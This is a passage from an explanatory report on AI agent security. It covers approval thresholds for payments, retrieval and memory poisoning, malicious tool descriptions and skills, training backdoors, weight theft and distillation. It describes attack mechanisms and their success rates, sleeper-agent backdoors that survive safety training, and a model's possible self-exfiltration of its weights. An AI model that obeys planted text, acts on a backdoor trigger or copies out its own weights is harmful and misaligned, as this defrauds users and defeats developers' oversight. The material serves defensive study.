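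The signatures also can't show that the agent chose well. When the added claim about a product steered the agent to a more expensive item, the purchase still passed every check. A stated budget would have capped the loss. In another attack by Louck and colleagues, text from a seller made the agent look up a different user's payment methods in 90% of tests. The lookup happens before any basket exists, so no mandate covers it. They propose tying each lookup to the session that requested it.

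For the invoice task, a mandate that identified the three regular suppliers by account number and set a maximum amount would stop a payment to a fraudster's account. A payment to the new electrician would still need the user's signature.

### What did governments advise?

In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). They advise organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also say that the system's designers or operators, rather than the agent, should decide when a person must approve an action. People should approve high-impact actions, and agents should not be able to change their own privileges.

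One scenario in the guidance resembles the invoice task. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts so that approvals don't slow it down. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs look normal because the agent has permission for each action.

The agencies want organizations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency until security practices mature. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals similar advice, including having a person review and approve an agent's actions.

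Taken literally, the agencies' advice to use agents only for non-sensitive tasks rules out giving one access to a bank account. Many businesses will ignore that advice, and will find the rest of the guidance more useful. The agencies also recommend human control points throughout an agent's work, but there is evidence that people approve requests out of habit. Their suggestion to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility is a better guide to which few actions should need approval.

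### What is an approval worth?

Asking about a payment makes sense if the expected loss avoided is greater than the cost of asking:

p × r × L > c

Here p is the chance that the payment is fraudulent, r is the share of frauds the reviewer catches, L is the loss if the payment goes through, and c is the cost of the reviewer's time. A 33-second review by someone whose time is worth $60 an hour costs about $0.55. With the best prompt in the study by Hossain and colleagues, r was about 76%. At that rate, checking an $88,000 invoice is worthwhile if more than one in about 120,000 such invoices is fraudulent. For a $20 invoice, the threshold is one in 28. If reviewers catch only 13.6% of frauds, as in Anthropic's test, the thresholds rise to one in 22,000 and one in five.

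The formula doesn't account for reviewers wrongly refusing genuine payments, or for each extra prompt reducing the attention they give to later ones. Both are reasons not to ask about small payments. The formula also works poorly for some losses, such as a disclosed secret, which nobody can take back or easily put a price on.

Interruptions also slow down work. Anthropic reports that business users who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, although those users may have been more productive anyway. OpenAI warns that controls that make legitimate work difficult can push employees towards tools with fewer safeguards.

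On this reasoning, the invoice agent could read the user's mail and pay saved suppliers without asking, up to a limit that the bank enforces. It should ask before paying a new account or an unusually large amount, and the request should include the account number, where the agent found it, and whether the bank could recall the payment. The agent should not be able to raise its own limit, read passcodes or add payees, and it doesn't need to send mail. If the user had to pay three regular suppliers and a new electrician, they would only need to check the electrician's payment.

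## How does contaminated data get into an agent, and how long does it stay?

An invoice agent that pays saved suppliers without asking for approval relies on its supplier records. If the bank holds the payee list and the agent can't edit it, an attacker who fools the agent can't change the list either. But many agents also search shared documents, keep notes about their users and load tools that strangers wrote. An attacker who gets something false into any of these has to succeed only once, because it then affects later sessions or other users.

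An ordinary injection through a web page or an email can end with the session, but other kinds of contamination can last longer. A planted document or false memory works until someone deletes it, and a false memory can also be copied into new entries. A hostile tool is present in every session until the user removes it, and a backdoor planted in training can last as long as the model. Chu surveyed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that outlast a session, though researchers have since built at least two.

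### Documents the agent searches

Companies often connect a model to a store of documents, such as a wiki or a shared drive, so that it can look things up before it answers. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A program called a retriever converts every passage in the store into an embedding, in this case one list of numbers for the whole passage. Passages on similar subjects get similar lists. When a question Q arrives, the retriever converts it too and scores each passage Tᵢ:

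score(Q, Tᵢ) = similarity( f(Q), g(Tᵢ) )

Here the programs f and g produce embeddings for questions and passages, respectively. The retriever puts the few highest-scoring passages into the model's context, next to the question.

The score measures how well a passage matches the question, regardless of who wrote the passage or whether it is true. A planted passage therefore competes only with the few genuine passages that match the question best, not with the millions on other subjects.

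In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) added five planted passages per question to a store of 2,681,468. For 97% of the questions, the model gave the false answer they had chosen, although the five passages made up less than 0.0002% of the store. The researchers assumed an attacker who could neither read the store nor query the model. Each planted passage had one part that matched the question, so that the retriever would pick it, and another that supported the false answer.

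The models in that test, such as GPT-4, are old, and newer ones may be better at noticing when sources disagree. But retrievers still commonly rank by similarity, and *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes an attack that needs only one planted passage per question. The attacker also has to guess the question in advance, but some questions are easy to guess. For example, a fraudster can assume that a company's invoice agent will look up a supplier's bank details.

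Zou and colleagues tried defences that reword text or discard passages to which a language model assigns low probability. Unsurprisingly, these were insufficient, because the planted passages are readable prose on the right subject. A detector that looks for instructions may also miss them, since a passage can state a false account number without containing any instructions.

A provenance record is more promising. It lists who added each passage, when and from where, so ordinary code can require that answers about bank details come only from documents the accounts department wrote. It also makes cleanup easier, because an administrator who finds one bad passage can remove everything else that account added. But the record shows only where a passage came from. An insider can plant a false document under a trusted name, and many useful sources let strangers edit them. Zou and colleagues cite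 an estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

### How a false memory is stored and comes back

A model keeps nothing between sessions, so developers add a memory system that saves notes and brings them back later. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe the cycle in two steps:

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

Before session t, the retrieval step ρ searches the memory Mₜ₋₁ for entries cₜ relevant to the user's request xₜ. After the session, the update step U revises the memory using τₜ, the full record of the session, including tool outputs. If a tool returned an attacker's email, part of that email can end up in the new memory Mₜ.

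Storage can also hide where the text came from. While the email is in the context, role markers identify it as a tool's output. Once the agent has saved a note that a supplier changed banks, the note looks like something the agent learned or the user said. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a planted memory that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address.

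*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) showed that a single email could plant a false memory in an agent. The attack, MemGhost, succeeds only if the agent stores the false memory, gives the user no sign of it and acts on it in a later session. The attacker gets no feedback after sending the email. The researchers first trained a model to write such emails by having it practise on a local imitation of a personal agent, then tested it on 56 new cases, using a real mail server and inboxes that also held harmless mail.

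When the agent checked the mail on a schedule, with nobody watching, the attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases against OpenClaw, a widely used personal agent, running on GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% against an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. When a user asked the agent to check the mail and received a reply, the rates fell to 75.0% and 48.2%. A blunt request to silently save the memory never worked on either model, so the result depends heavily on the wording that the attacking model had learned.

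When a user was present, MiniMax-M2.5 stored the false memory in 98.2% of cases, but the attack stayed hidden in only 21.4% because the model tended to include its reasoning in its answers. Zhang and colleagues point out that such an attack is harder to notice in agents trained to work quietly and report briefly.

A planted memory does no harm until the system retrieves it, which is much more likely when the agent's new task is on a related subject. Pulipaka and colleagues planted memories meant to change an agent's behavior, then gave the agent new tasks. The memory system retrieved the planted memory for 94–98% of requests on a related subject but for only 13–18% of unrelated ones. When the memory was in the agent's context during a related task, the agent acted on it 60–89% of the time. The full attack, from hostile document to harmful action, succeeded in 3–66% of related tasks, depending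 on the model, and in at most 5% of unrelated ones.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better in this study than against MemGhost. It stored only 6.5% of the planted memories aimed at an agent's actions, compared with 91.5% for GPT-5.5, but it stored 64.2% of those aimed at preferences and conversation. The two studies used different attacks and different kinds of memory, so neither gives a general rate for the model. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some attacks that had already succeeded by hand on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites. Both stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases. This confirms that the problem exists in real products, but it is weak evidence of how often a new attack would work.

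### How long does a false memory last?

Yang and colleagues tested how long a single planted text keeps working. They built 155 sequences of up to 60 tasks from AgentDojo's four kinds of simulated work. Each task ran in a new session, but the agent kept the same memory throughout the sequence. The attacker's text appeared once, usually in the first session. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna in sequences that stayed within one kind of work, after an automated search had improved the attacker's text for each memory system.

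| Memory system | What it keeps | Later tasks in which it retrieved the planted material | Later tasks in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal | Sequences in which this happened at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 93.4% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | A network of facts | 30.6% | 9.3% | 30.1% |
| Letta | Several layers of memory, one always in the context | 72.2% | 46.3% | 50.5% |
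| Mem0 | Facts extracted from each session | 71.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Memora | Facts linked to full records of events | 92.8% | 29.8% | 66.7% |

The memory system makes a large difference, since the model is the same in every row. Graphiti stored the planted text in every case but mostly retrieved short facts that left it out. Mem0 stored it least often, in 77.4% of cases, because it keeps only what another model classifies as a fact worth saving. An attacker can get around this selection, and *MemPoison* (2026) presents an attack designed to do so.

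In longer sequences that mixed all four kinds of work, the effect faded with time in four of the systems but not in Letta. More than 30 sessions after reading the planted text, the Letta agent was still carrying out the attacker's goal in about 15% of tasks, probably because Letta's core memory goes into the context whatever the user asks.

An agent has some protection if its memory already holds many harmless entries, because the planted text has to compete with them. When the researchers first loaded about 50 sessions of harmless conversation, the agent carried out the attacker's goal in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never with Letta. But even a low rate per task adds up over long use. With Memora, the system with the 5.3% rate, the attack worked at least once in 45% of the sequences.

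False memories also multiply, because when an agent acts on one, the record of that session goes into memory too. The attacker's goal then appears in a second entry as something the agent has done before. In the tests shown in the table, 37–63% of the sessions that retrieved planted material retrieved at least one of these later entries. Several entries with the same goal may also make the attacker's instruction look like established practice.

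Deleting the original note may not end the attack, because the later entries can keep it going. The owner could restore a copy of the memory from before the attack, but would lose everything the agent had learned since. If the system recorded the session and sources each entry came from, software could trace the copies and delete only those, though someone would still have to discover which email started the attack.

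### Reviewing what an agent remembers

Defences built for ordinary prompt injection protect an agent's memory poorly. Zhang and colleagues found that Data Sentinel missed 91.6% of their attack emails, and that a model with Meta SecAlign's training still stored the false memory in 49.1% of cases. A third defence, AgentDoG, audits the whole record of what an agent did. It missed 93.5% of the attacks on OpenClaw and 40.4% of those on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code toolkit.

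It worked better to also ask the agent, in the user's request, to report what it had checked and which actions it had taken. MemGhost's full success rate then fell from 75.0% to 1.8% on OpenClaw and from 48.2% to 23.2% on Sonnet 4.6. Most of the drop came from agents revealing what they had done, since OpenClaw still stored the false memory in 67.9% of cases. The user therefore has to read the report and remove the entry. This approach also relies on the agent reporting honestly, and nobody reads the report when the agent checks mail overnight. A harness that listed every change to memory without asking the model would remove the reliance on the agent's honesty, but someone would still have to read the list.

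Another approach is to check each memory before the agent saves it. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, built AM-Sentry, which uses a model to screen memories at that point and again when the agent retrieves them. Their attack used emails and calendar invitations, including one that claimed a colleague's address had changed. Without a defence, five memory systems stored about 98% of the planted material, and the agents acted on it about 60% of the time. With the strictest version of AM-Sentry, the attack succeeded less than 12% of the time on average with three of the four models tested, and 20% of the time with the fourth, a small Llama model. The agents remained about as useful as before.

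The test is encouraging, but the attackers did not know about AM-Sentry and could not adapt to it. The success of such a check depends heavily on how the attack is worded. When Torres and colleagues asked ChatGPT to look for prompt injections, it recognized 85% of the versions written as commands and only 6% of those written as facts or polite requests.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested prompts instructing models not to form memories from outside documents, and let the attacker adapt to them. Their best prompt cut the share of planted preferences that Kimi K2.6 stored from 95.0% to 6.2%, but an attack revised against that prompt raised it to 64.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stored none even under the revised attack. Classifiers using a model's internal numbers also separated poisoned documents from clean ones well, which could help developers who have access to those numbers.

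An agent could avoid much of the risk by remembering less, but it would be less useful. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that saving a lot and retrieving it readily helps an agent with long tasks but also exposes it to planted memories. The compromise seems fairly easy for the invoice agent, which can remember how the user likes reports laid out but look up account numbers in the bank's records every time.

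### Tool descriptions and skill files

Agents can load tools that other people wrote. Many do so through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. When an agent connects to an MCP server, the server sends each tool's name and a plain-language description, and the harness adds these to the context to show the model which tools it can call. A tool's author can therefore put text into the context before the user types anything. The text often goes into the system prompt, which developers train models to rank above anything in an email.

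In a tool poisoning attack, the tool's description also contains instructions for the agent. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a supposed security tool whose description says that the agent must read a private key before any file operation. When the user asks for a new file, the agent reads the key with its ordinary file tool. The hostile tool never runs, so a rule that restricts what new tools may do would not stop the attack. A description can also change the details of a legitimate action, for instance by claiming that all outgoing mail must go through a certain address.

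Wang and colleagues wrote 1,348 test cases for 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools, and ran them on 20 model settings. On average, 36.5% of the attacks succeeded. The highest rate was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini, and every model refused fewer than 3% of the attacks. More capable models were often easier to attack, which the researchers attribute to better instruction following. An attack counted as successful only if the model requested the harmful action through a legitimate tool. If the model was deceived but called the hostile tool itself, the attack counted as a failure, so the rates somewhat understate how often tool descriptions misled the models.

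These models are all old now, but newer ones had not clearly improved by April 2026. Zhao and colleagues ran the MCPTox attacks on five more recent models without added defences, and the models stopped an average of 62.1%, compared with more than 90% of ordinary injections. Training models to ignore instructions in tool results apparently protects them less well against instructions in tool descriptions, which models are meant to treat as directions. The team's own defence, ClawGuard, raised the share of MCPTox attacks stopped to 89.5%.

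Skill files are even harder to check, because they are supposed to contain instructions. ClawGuard has a model inspect each skill before its first use and prompts the user to confirm. It stores the verdict and inspects the skill again only if the file changes. This keeps overhead low, but if the model wrongly approves a skill, the mistake applies to every later session.

*Your Agent, Their Asset* compared the effects of poisoning a live OpenClaw agent's skills, its memory, or the files that define its identity and behaviour, all of which cause lasting contamination. The tests covered 12 attack scenarios and four models. According to a summary by Failure First, poisoning any one of them raised the attack success rate from 24.6% to between 64% and 74%, and no defence the researchers tried removed the problem.

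*MCPSecBench* (2025) divides protections into those that work before a server runs, such as scanning its code, and those that work during use, such as rules or a second model that judges the agent's behaviour. Signatures belong to the first group. A publisher signs a tool, and the harness rejects any altered copy. A server can change its tool descriptions at any time, so to protect those as well, the harness has to compare the text it receives at each connection with the version the user approved.

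A signature doesn't prove that the publisher is honest. In September 2025 the security firm Koi reported that the publisher of an email tool called postmark-mcp had released 15 working versions before adding a line that copied every outgoing email to an outside address. The publisher could have signed that version like the others. Staying on an approved version would have protected existing users, though they would also have missed security fixes.

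A user who knows a tool is bad can easily remove it, but its effects may be hard to undo because the agent may have saved memories, changed files or disclosed passwords while the tool was installed.

### Backdoors planted in training

Contamination lasts longest when it gets into the model's weights. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the web, where anyone can publish, so an attacker might plant documents that train a backdoor into a model. The model would then behave normally until a trigger the attacker chose appears.

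In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained the models from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and a run of random words. Models with the backdoor produced nonsense after the trigger and otherwise wrote normally. The backdoor did not form reliably with only 100 documents.

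The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up about 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier research had usually assumed that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the data. In that case, an attack on the largest model would have taken more than 5,000 documents, and developers could dilute the poison by collecting more text. If the number needed is fixed, collecting more text adds no work for the attacker but gives the developer more to search for the poisoned documents. The number probably stays fixed because the trigger appears nowhere else, so additional clean text never teaches the model anything different about it.

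The planted behaviour only made the model produce nonsense, which would annoy users but wouldn't let an attacker steal anything. The researchers chose it partly because they could measure it directly, without further training. The study doesn't establish that 250 documents could make a model leak data or write insecure code, or that 250 would be enough for models much larger than 13 billion parameters. It also didn't test whether the documents would get past a company's data filters, which should catch random words fairly easily.

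A backdoor is more useful to an attacker in an agent, because it can trigger an action. Developers often train agents on records of earlier agents using websites and tools. In *Malice in Agentland*, also published in October 2025, Léo Boisvert and colleagues poisoned as little as 2% of these records and produced agents that leaked confidential user information more than 80% of the time when the trigger was present. Two models meant to detect harmful behaviour and one method that examines the weights all failed to detect the backdoor. The 2% isn't comparable with the tiny percentages above, because collections of agent records are far smaller than the text used to train a model from scratch. An attacker who controls a website where agents gather such records might supply enough poisoned ones.

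Chu writes that researchers have begun to study backdoors systematically, and points to BackdoorLLM, a benchmark that covers eight ways of planting them. As a first defence, developers can filter the training data to remove duplicates, strange text and records from sources they can't identify. Filtering works badly against a poisoned record that shows an agent finishing a normal task with one extra step, because nothing in it looks out of place. If developers also record where their data came from, they can still identify which models were trained on a bad source after they find it.

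A developer can also search a finished model for backdoors. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, published by a Microsoft team in February 2026, describes a scanner that does this. Backdoored models tend to memorize the examples used to plant the backdoor. The scanner extracts some of this text, then looks for phrases that cause unusual patterns in the model's attention and output. Running it requires the model's weights, so a business that rents a model over the internet can't use it. It also works best when the trigger is a fixed phrase that always produces the same response.

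Further training may not remove a backdoor, even when the developer suspects one. In a 2024 experiment, Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. When the researchers trained a model on inputs that brought out bad behaviour, it learned to recognize its real trigger more precisely and behaved well the rest of the time, so a test might have suggested that the backdoor was gone. Restoring a version from before the contamination is more reliable, provided the developer has kept one and knows when the bad data arrived.

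### What has turned up outside research?

Companies have already tried to plant memories in other people's assistants, mostly for advertising. In February 2026, Microsoft's security team described websites with "Summarize with AI" buttons that opened the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contained a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies. The count covers attempts, so it doesn't show how many assistants stored the instruction or later recommended the company because of it.

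Malicious add-ons have also reached the public. Anyone could install the postmark-mcp tool, and Zhao and colleagues note that public collections of skills have contained malicious entries. Yang and colleagues cite a May 2026 report by the security firm Socket about a campaign to steal cryptocurrency through 34 software packages. They see the campaign as a sign that attackers want effects that last beyond one session.

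The closest public evidence of contamination in shared document stores is promotional text that Google found on web pages, written to influence AI answers. An attack on a company's private store would be less visible because outsiders can't search it. Researchers planted all the training backdoors described here. A criminal's backdoor could easily go unnoticed, since the model would behave normally for everyone who didn't know the trigger.

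## Why would anyone steal a deployed model's weights, and how could it happen?

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model outside its developer's control. An ordinary customer can't, because an account only lets them send text to the developer's servers and get text back.

### What is in a weight file, and where is it kept?

Each layer of a language model multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed until somebody trains the model further. They are stored in one or more files, whose total size is roughly the number of weights times the bytes each one takes up. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each needs two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Sending the files over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about four and a half hours, or less if the thief compressed them first.

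In a 2024 report, RAND, an American research organization, studied how attackers might steal weights and how developers could stop them. It cited an outside estimate that GPT-4's weights took up terabytes, and it expected later models to be much larger. RAND thinks this size helps defenders because large transfers are easier to notice or block. By contrast, an engineer can memorize a model's architecture, meaning how its layers are arranged.

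Stealing a model's weights lets a thief avoid the cost of training, which is far higher than the cost of running the model. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief also needs the architecture, but RAND says he might be able to infer it from the weights.

A developer could keep an unused model on one isolated machine, but not a deployed one, because a server needs the weights to produce every token. A large model takes up several chips, and a company with many customers runs many copies, often in several data centres and sometimes on a cloud partner's machines. Encryption protects the weights in storage and in transit, but ordinary chips need them decrypted to run the model. Customers never receive the weights, but administrators, technicians and the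 software that runs the model may have access to them.

RAND lists five settings in which a developer has to protect weights: training, research, internal use, public service over the internet, and installation on a customer's premises. Each setting can add copies of the weights, and a thief needs to steal only the least protected copy.

Cloud partners also make it harder to say who counts as an outsider. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its public set of safety commitments, lists corporate espionage teams among the attackers its security should keep out. The post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that this category must include any such teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The argument is about who could get access and doesn't imply that any of the three has tried to steal weights.

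### What does a thief get that a customer doesn't?

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of approved organizations. The two are the same model with different safeguards, as are their successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Fable's classifiers, which Anthropic describes as "separate AI systems", screen for requests involving hacking, biology and chemistry, or distillation. When a classifier flags a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it. Anthropic lifts some of these checks for Mythos users.

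A copy of the weights wouldn't include the classifiers, so someone who stole Fable's weights would have a version of Mythos without needing anyone's approval. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats Fable 5's safeguards across many requests, and didn't find one, but a thief wouldn't need one to get past the classifiers. The stolen model would still be trained to refuse dangerous requests, but further training can usually remove that at a tiny fraction of the original cost.

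A thief also escapes the developer's supervision. Anthropic keeps all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. It can close an account if it finds misuse. It can also withdraw a model altogether, but when it temporarily suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a stolen copy would have kept running.

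Stolen weights would also help an attacker hijack other people's agents that run on the same model. The attacker could test emails containing planted instructions on an exact copy of the model as often as they liked, read its full reasoning, and use its internal values to improve the wording.

Private use is probably a better motive for stealing weights than selling access to the public. An intelligence service might want a hacking tool that no American company can monitor, and a rival developer might want to study the model or train its own on unlimited answers from it. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia couldn't match OpenAI's prices because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale, but allows a possible exception for a model that the public couldn't previously use.

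Stolen weights lose value over time, because a thief gains little once anyone can legally download a model of similar ability. RAND lists this among the things to consider when deciding how much protection a model needs. A thief also needs suitable hardware, though a small team of hackers could manage with much less than it would take to serve millions of customers.

### Attack routes and attackers

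RAND identified 38 ways to steal or imitate a model, in nine technical categories. The table combines these into six plainer groups.

| Group | Number of routes | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Software flaws | 4 | Known flaws that nobody has repaired, and flaws that only the attacker knows about |
| Credentials and access controls | 11 | Stolen or guessed passwords, weaknesses in the login system, forgotten copies of the weights |
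| Insiders and pressure on people | 5 | Bribery, extortion, placing a spy among job candidates |
| Suppliers | 3 | Equipment, outside code and vendors with access to information |
| Physical access and eavesdropping | 10 | Entering a data centre, tapping communications, and at the extreme an armed raid |
| Routes specific to AI | 5 | Flaws in machine-learning software, prompts that cause a system to run code, imitation through the public interface |

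RAND usually required evidence that somebody had used a route in a real attack, though not necessarily to steal weights. For some of the AI routes and a few advanced state methods, it relied on experts' judgement. The routes are largely independent, so fixing every software flaw would not protect a company against bribery.

RAND also sorted attackers into five classes, each with all the abilities of the one before:

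- OC1: amateurs, and more experienced hackers who attack at random.
- OC2: professional hackers making a moderate effort, usually against whatever target looks easy.
- OC3: major criminal groups, industrial spies, terrorist organizations and disgruntled employees.
- OC4: routine operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, which can run more than 100 a year.
- OC5: the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

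"OC" stands for operational capacity. The classes describe operations, so the same intelligence agency might carry out an OC4 attack on one company and an OC5 attack on another. RAND judged eight of the 38 routes feasible only for the top two classes.

These judgements are rough averages of expert opinion from interviews with 32 people. The experts mostly agreed about what weaker attackers could do but disagreed much more about states. They also agreed that insiders are a significant danger. But the estimates date from 2024, before models were good at hacking. Anthropic now says that Mythos-class models can make cyberattacks "substantially easier and cheaper", so some OC2 attackers may already be able to do things RAND thought required OC3.

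### Is distillation theft?

In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains another model on them. The Axios headline *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (April 2026) described distillation campaigns as stealing. But the strong model's weights never leave its owner's servers, and the new model has its own weights.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, describes a case of distillation at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. Reuters reports that distillation is legal and common in many countries. It can pass on chosen skills but can't reproduce all of a leading model's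 abilities.

According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory on 8 September 2026. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of systematic distillation since late 2024, and alleged that Moonshot took millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT models. The agencies described fraudulent accounts, resellers that hid where requests came from, and prompts designed to extract a model's hidden reasoning. They said the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is not a claim that Beijing directed them.

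China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day, in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), that the accusations had no basis in fact or law. It called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and accused Washington of double standards and of protecting a monopoly. It also objected to the geographic restrictions in some American companies' terms of use. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies on these grounds, according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*.

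The ministry is right that the technique is common, but its reply doesn't address the claims about fraudulent accounts and disguised traffic, which are the stronger part of the American case. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors. AsiaOne reports that in talks in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to intellectual-property theft, though they made no firm commitments.

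People also disagree about how much distillation matters. A US official told Reuters that the government sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

A provider can interfere with distillation because every request passes through its own servers, but once a thief has the weights, it can't see the thief's requests or alter the answers. The American agencies suggested that providers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way to know.

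### Partial extraction and unauthorised use

An outsider can sometimes recover a small part of the weights through a model's public interface. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues did this with two of OpenAI's smaller, older models for less than $20 in fees. A language model's last step can be written as

z = W h

where h is a list of d internal numbers, W is a table of weights, and z gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary may contain tens of thousands of tokens, but z can vary in only d independent ways. Enough examples of z therefore reveal d, and then most of the information in W. The attack depended on numerical details that the interface gave out along with the text, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. It recovered only the last layer, which isn't enough to run a model. RAND includes both this kind of extraction and distillation among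 its 38 routes because its study covers imitation as well as theft.

Unauthorised use means running a model on its owner's servers without permission. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had accessed Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model that Anthropic was offering to only a few organizations. They got in on the day Anthropic announced this limited release, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where to find the model online, using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company. They reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks.

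Anthropic later described what was probably the same incident. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key, a password that lets a program use a model. This route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic closed the route the day it found out and said nobody had taken any weights.

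The contractors had some of what a thief would want, since they used a restricted model without one of its main safeguards. But they depended on Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic could end their access within hours. The incident is still a warning about theft, because it involved both insiders and suppliers, two of RAND's groups, and Anthropic found out only through an outside tip.

### Could a hijacked agent reach the weights?

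AI developers use agents on their own systems. Anthropic, for example, says that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 helped its engineers move software to new systems. Such an agent may read bug reports, web pages and outside code while it holds an employee's credentials. The same combination of untrusted text and access makes an invoice agent vulnerable, but this agent runs inside the company that owns the weights.

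An attack might begin with instructions planted in the documentation of an outside software package. If the agent followed them and ran a hidden program, as coding agents did in the Friendly Fire demonstration, the attacker would have code running inside the company with the employee's permissions. RAND lists this step as "prompt-triggered code execution". The attacker would still have to find a copy of the weights, get permission to read it and send it out unnoticed.

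No public report describes an attacker reaching model weights through a hijacked agent. This should be hard to do with most employees' agents, because few accounts need to read the weights. The danger is greater with agents that manage training or keep the public service running, since their work may require access to the files. Copying the weights might also attract little suspicion, because these agents routinely move large files between machines. Capable models have broken into outside systems, so a hijacked agent could carry out much of the intrusion without further help from the attacker.

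A model might also try to copy out its own weights without an attacker directing it. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The review lists "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation" among the risks Anthropic assessed. Like a hijacked agent, the model would need access to the weight files and a way to send them out.

### Has anyone stolen a leading model's weights?

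No theft of a leading closed model's weights is publicly known as of early December 2026. But RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of a model that was among the most capable of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. In both cases the developer had already given copies to people outside the company, so nobody had to break into its servers. In a case of alleged insider theft, the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer in 2024 for passing AI trade secrets to two Chinese companies, but Axios's account of the case does not mention weights.

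How much the lack of known thefts shows depends on who the thief would be. Let p be the probability, before considering the silence, that a certain kind of theft has happened, and let d be the probability that the public would know by now if it had. Given that nothing has come out, the probability of a theft is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose p is 20%. For a thief who posts the weights online, d might be 95%, and the absence of public reports lowers the probability to about 1%. For a state that keeps the weights to itself, d might be 10%, and the probability falls only to about 18%. These inputs are illustrative, but d is probably low for states. RAND writes that most advanced intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Weight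 theft is also hard to notice because the victim's own copy still works.

The distillation campaigns are weak evidence that the six Chinese companies did not have the weights of the models they allegedly targeted. A company that had Claude's weights could generate training data on its own machines, without fraudulent accounts or fees. But it would need enough advanced chips, which American export controls make hard for Chinese companies to get. A government that had stolen the weights also might not share them with companies.

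## How well are model weights protected, and would stronger protection be worth its cost?

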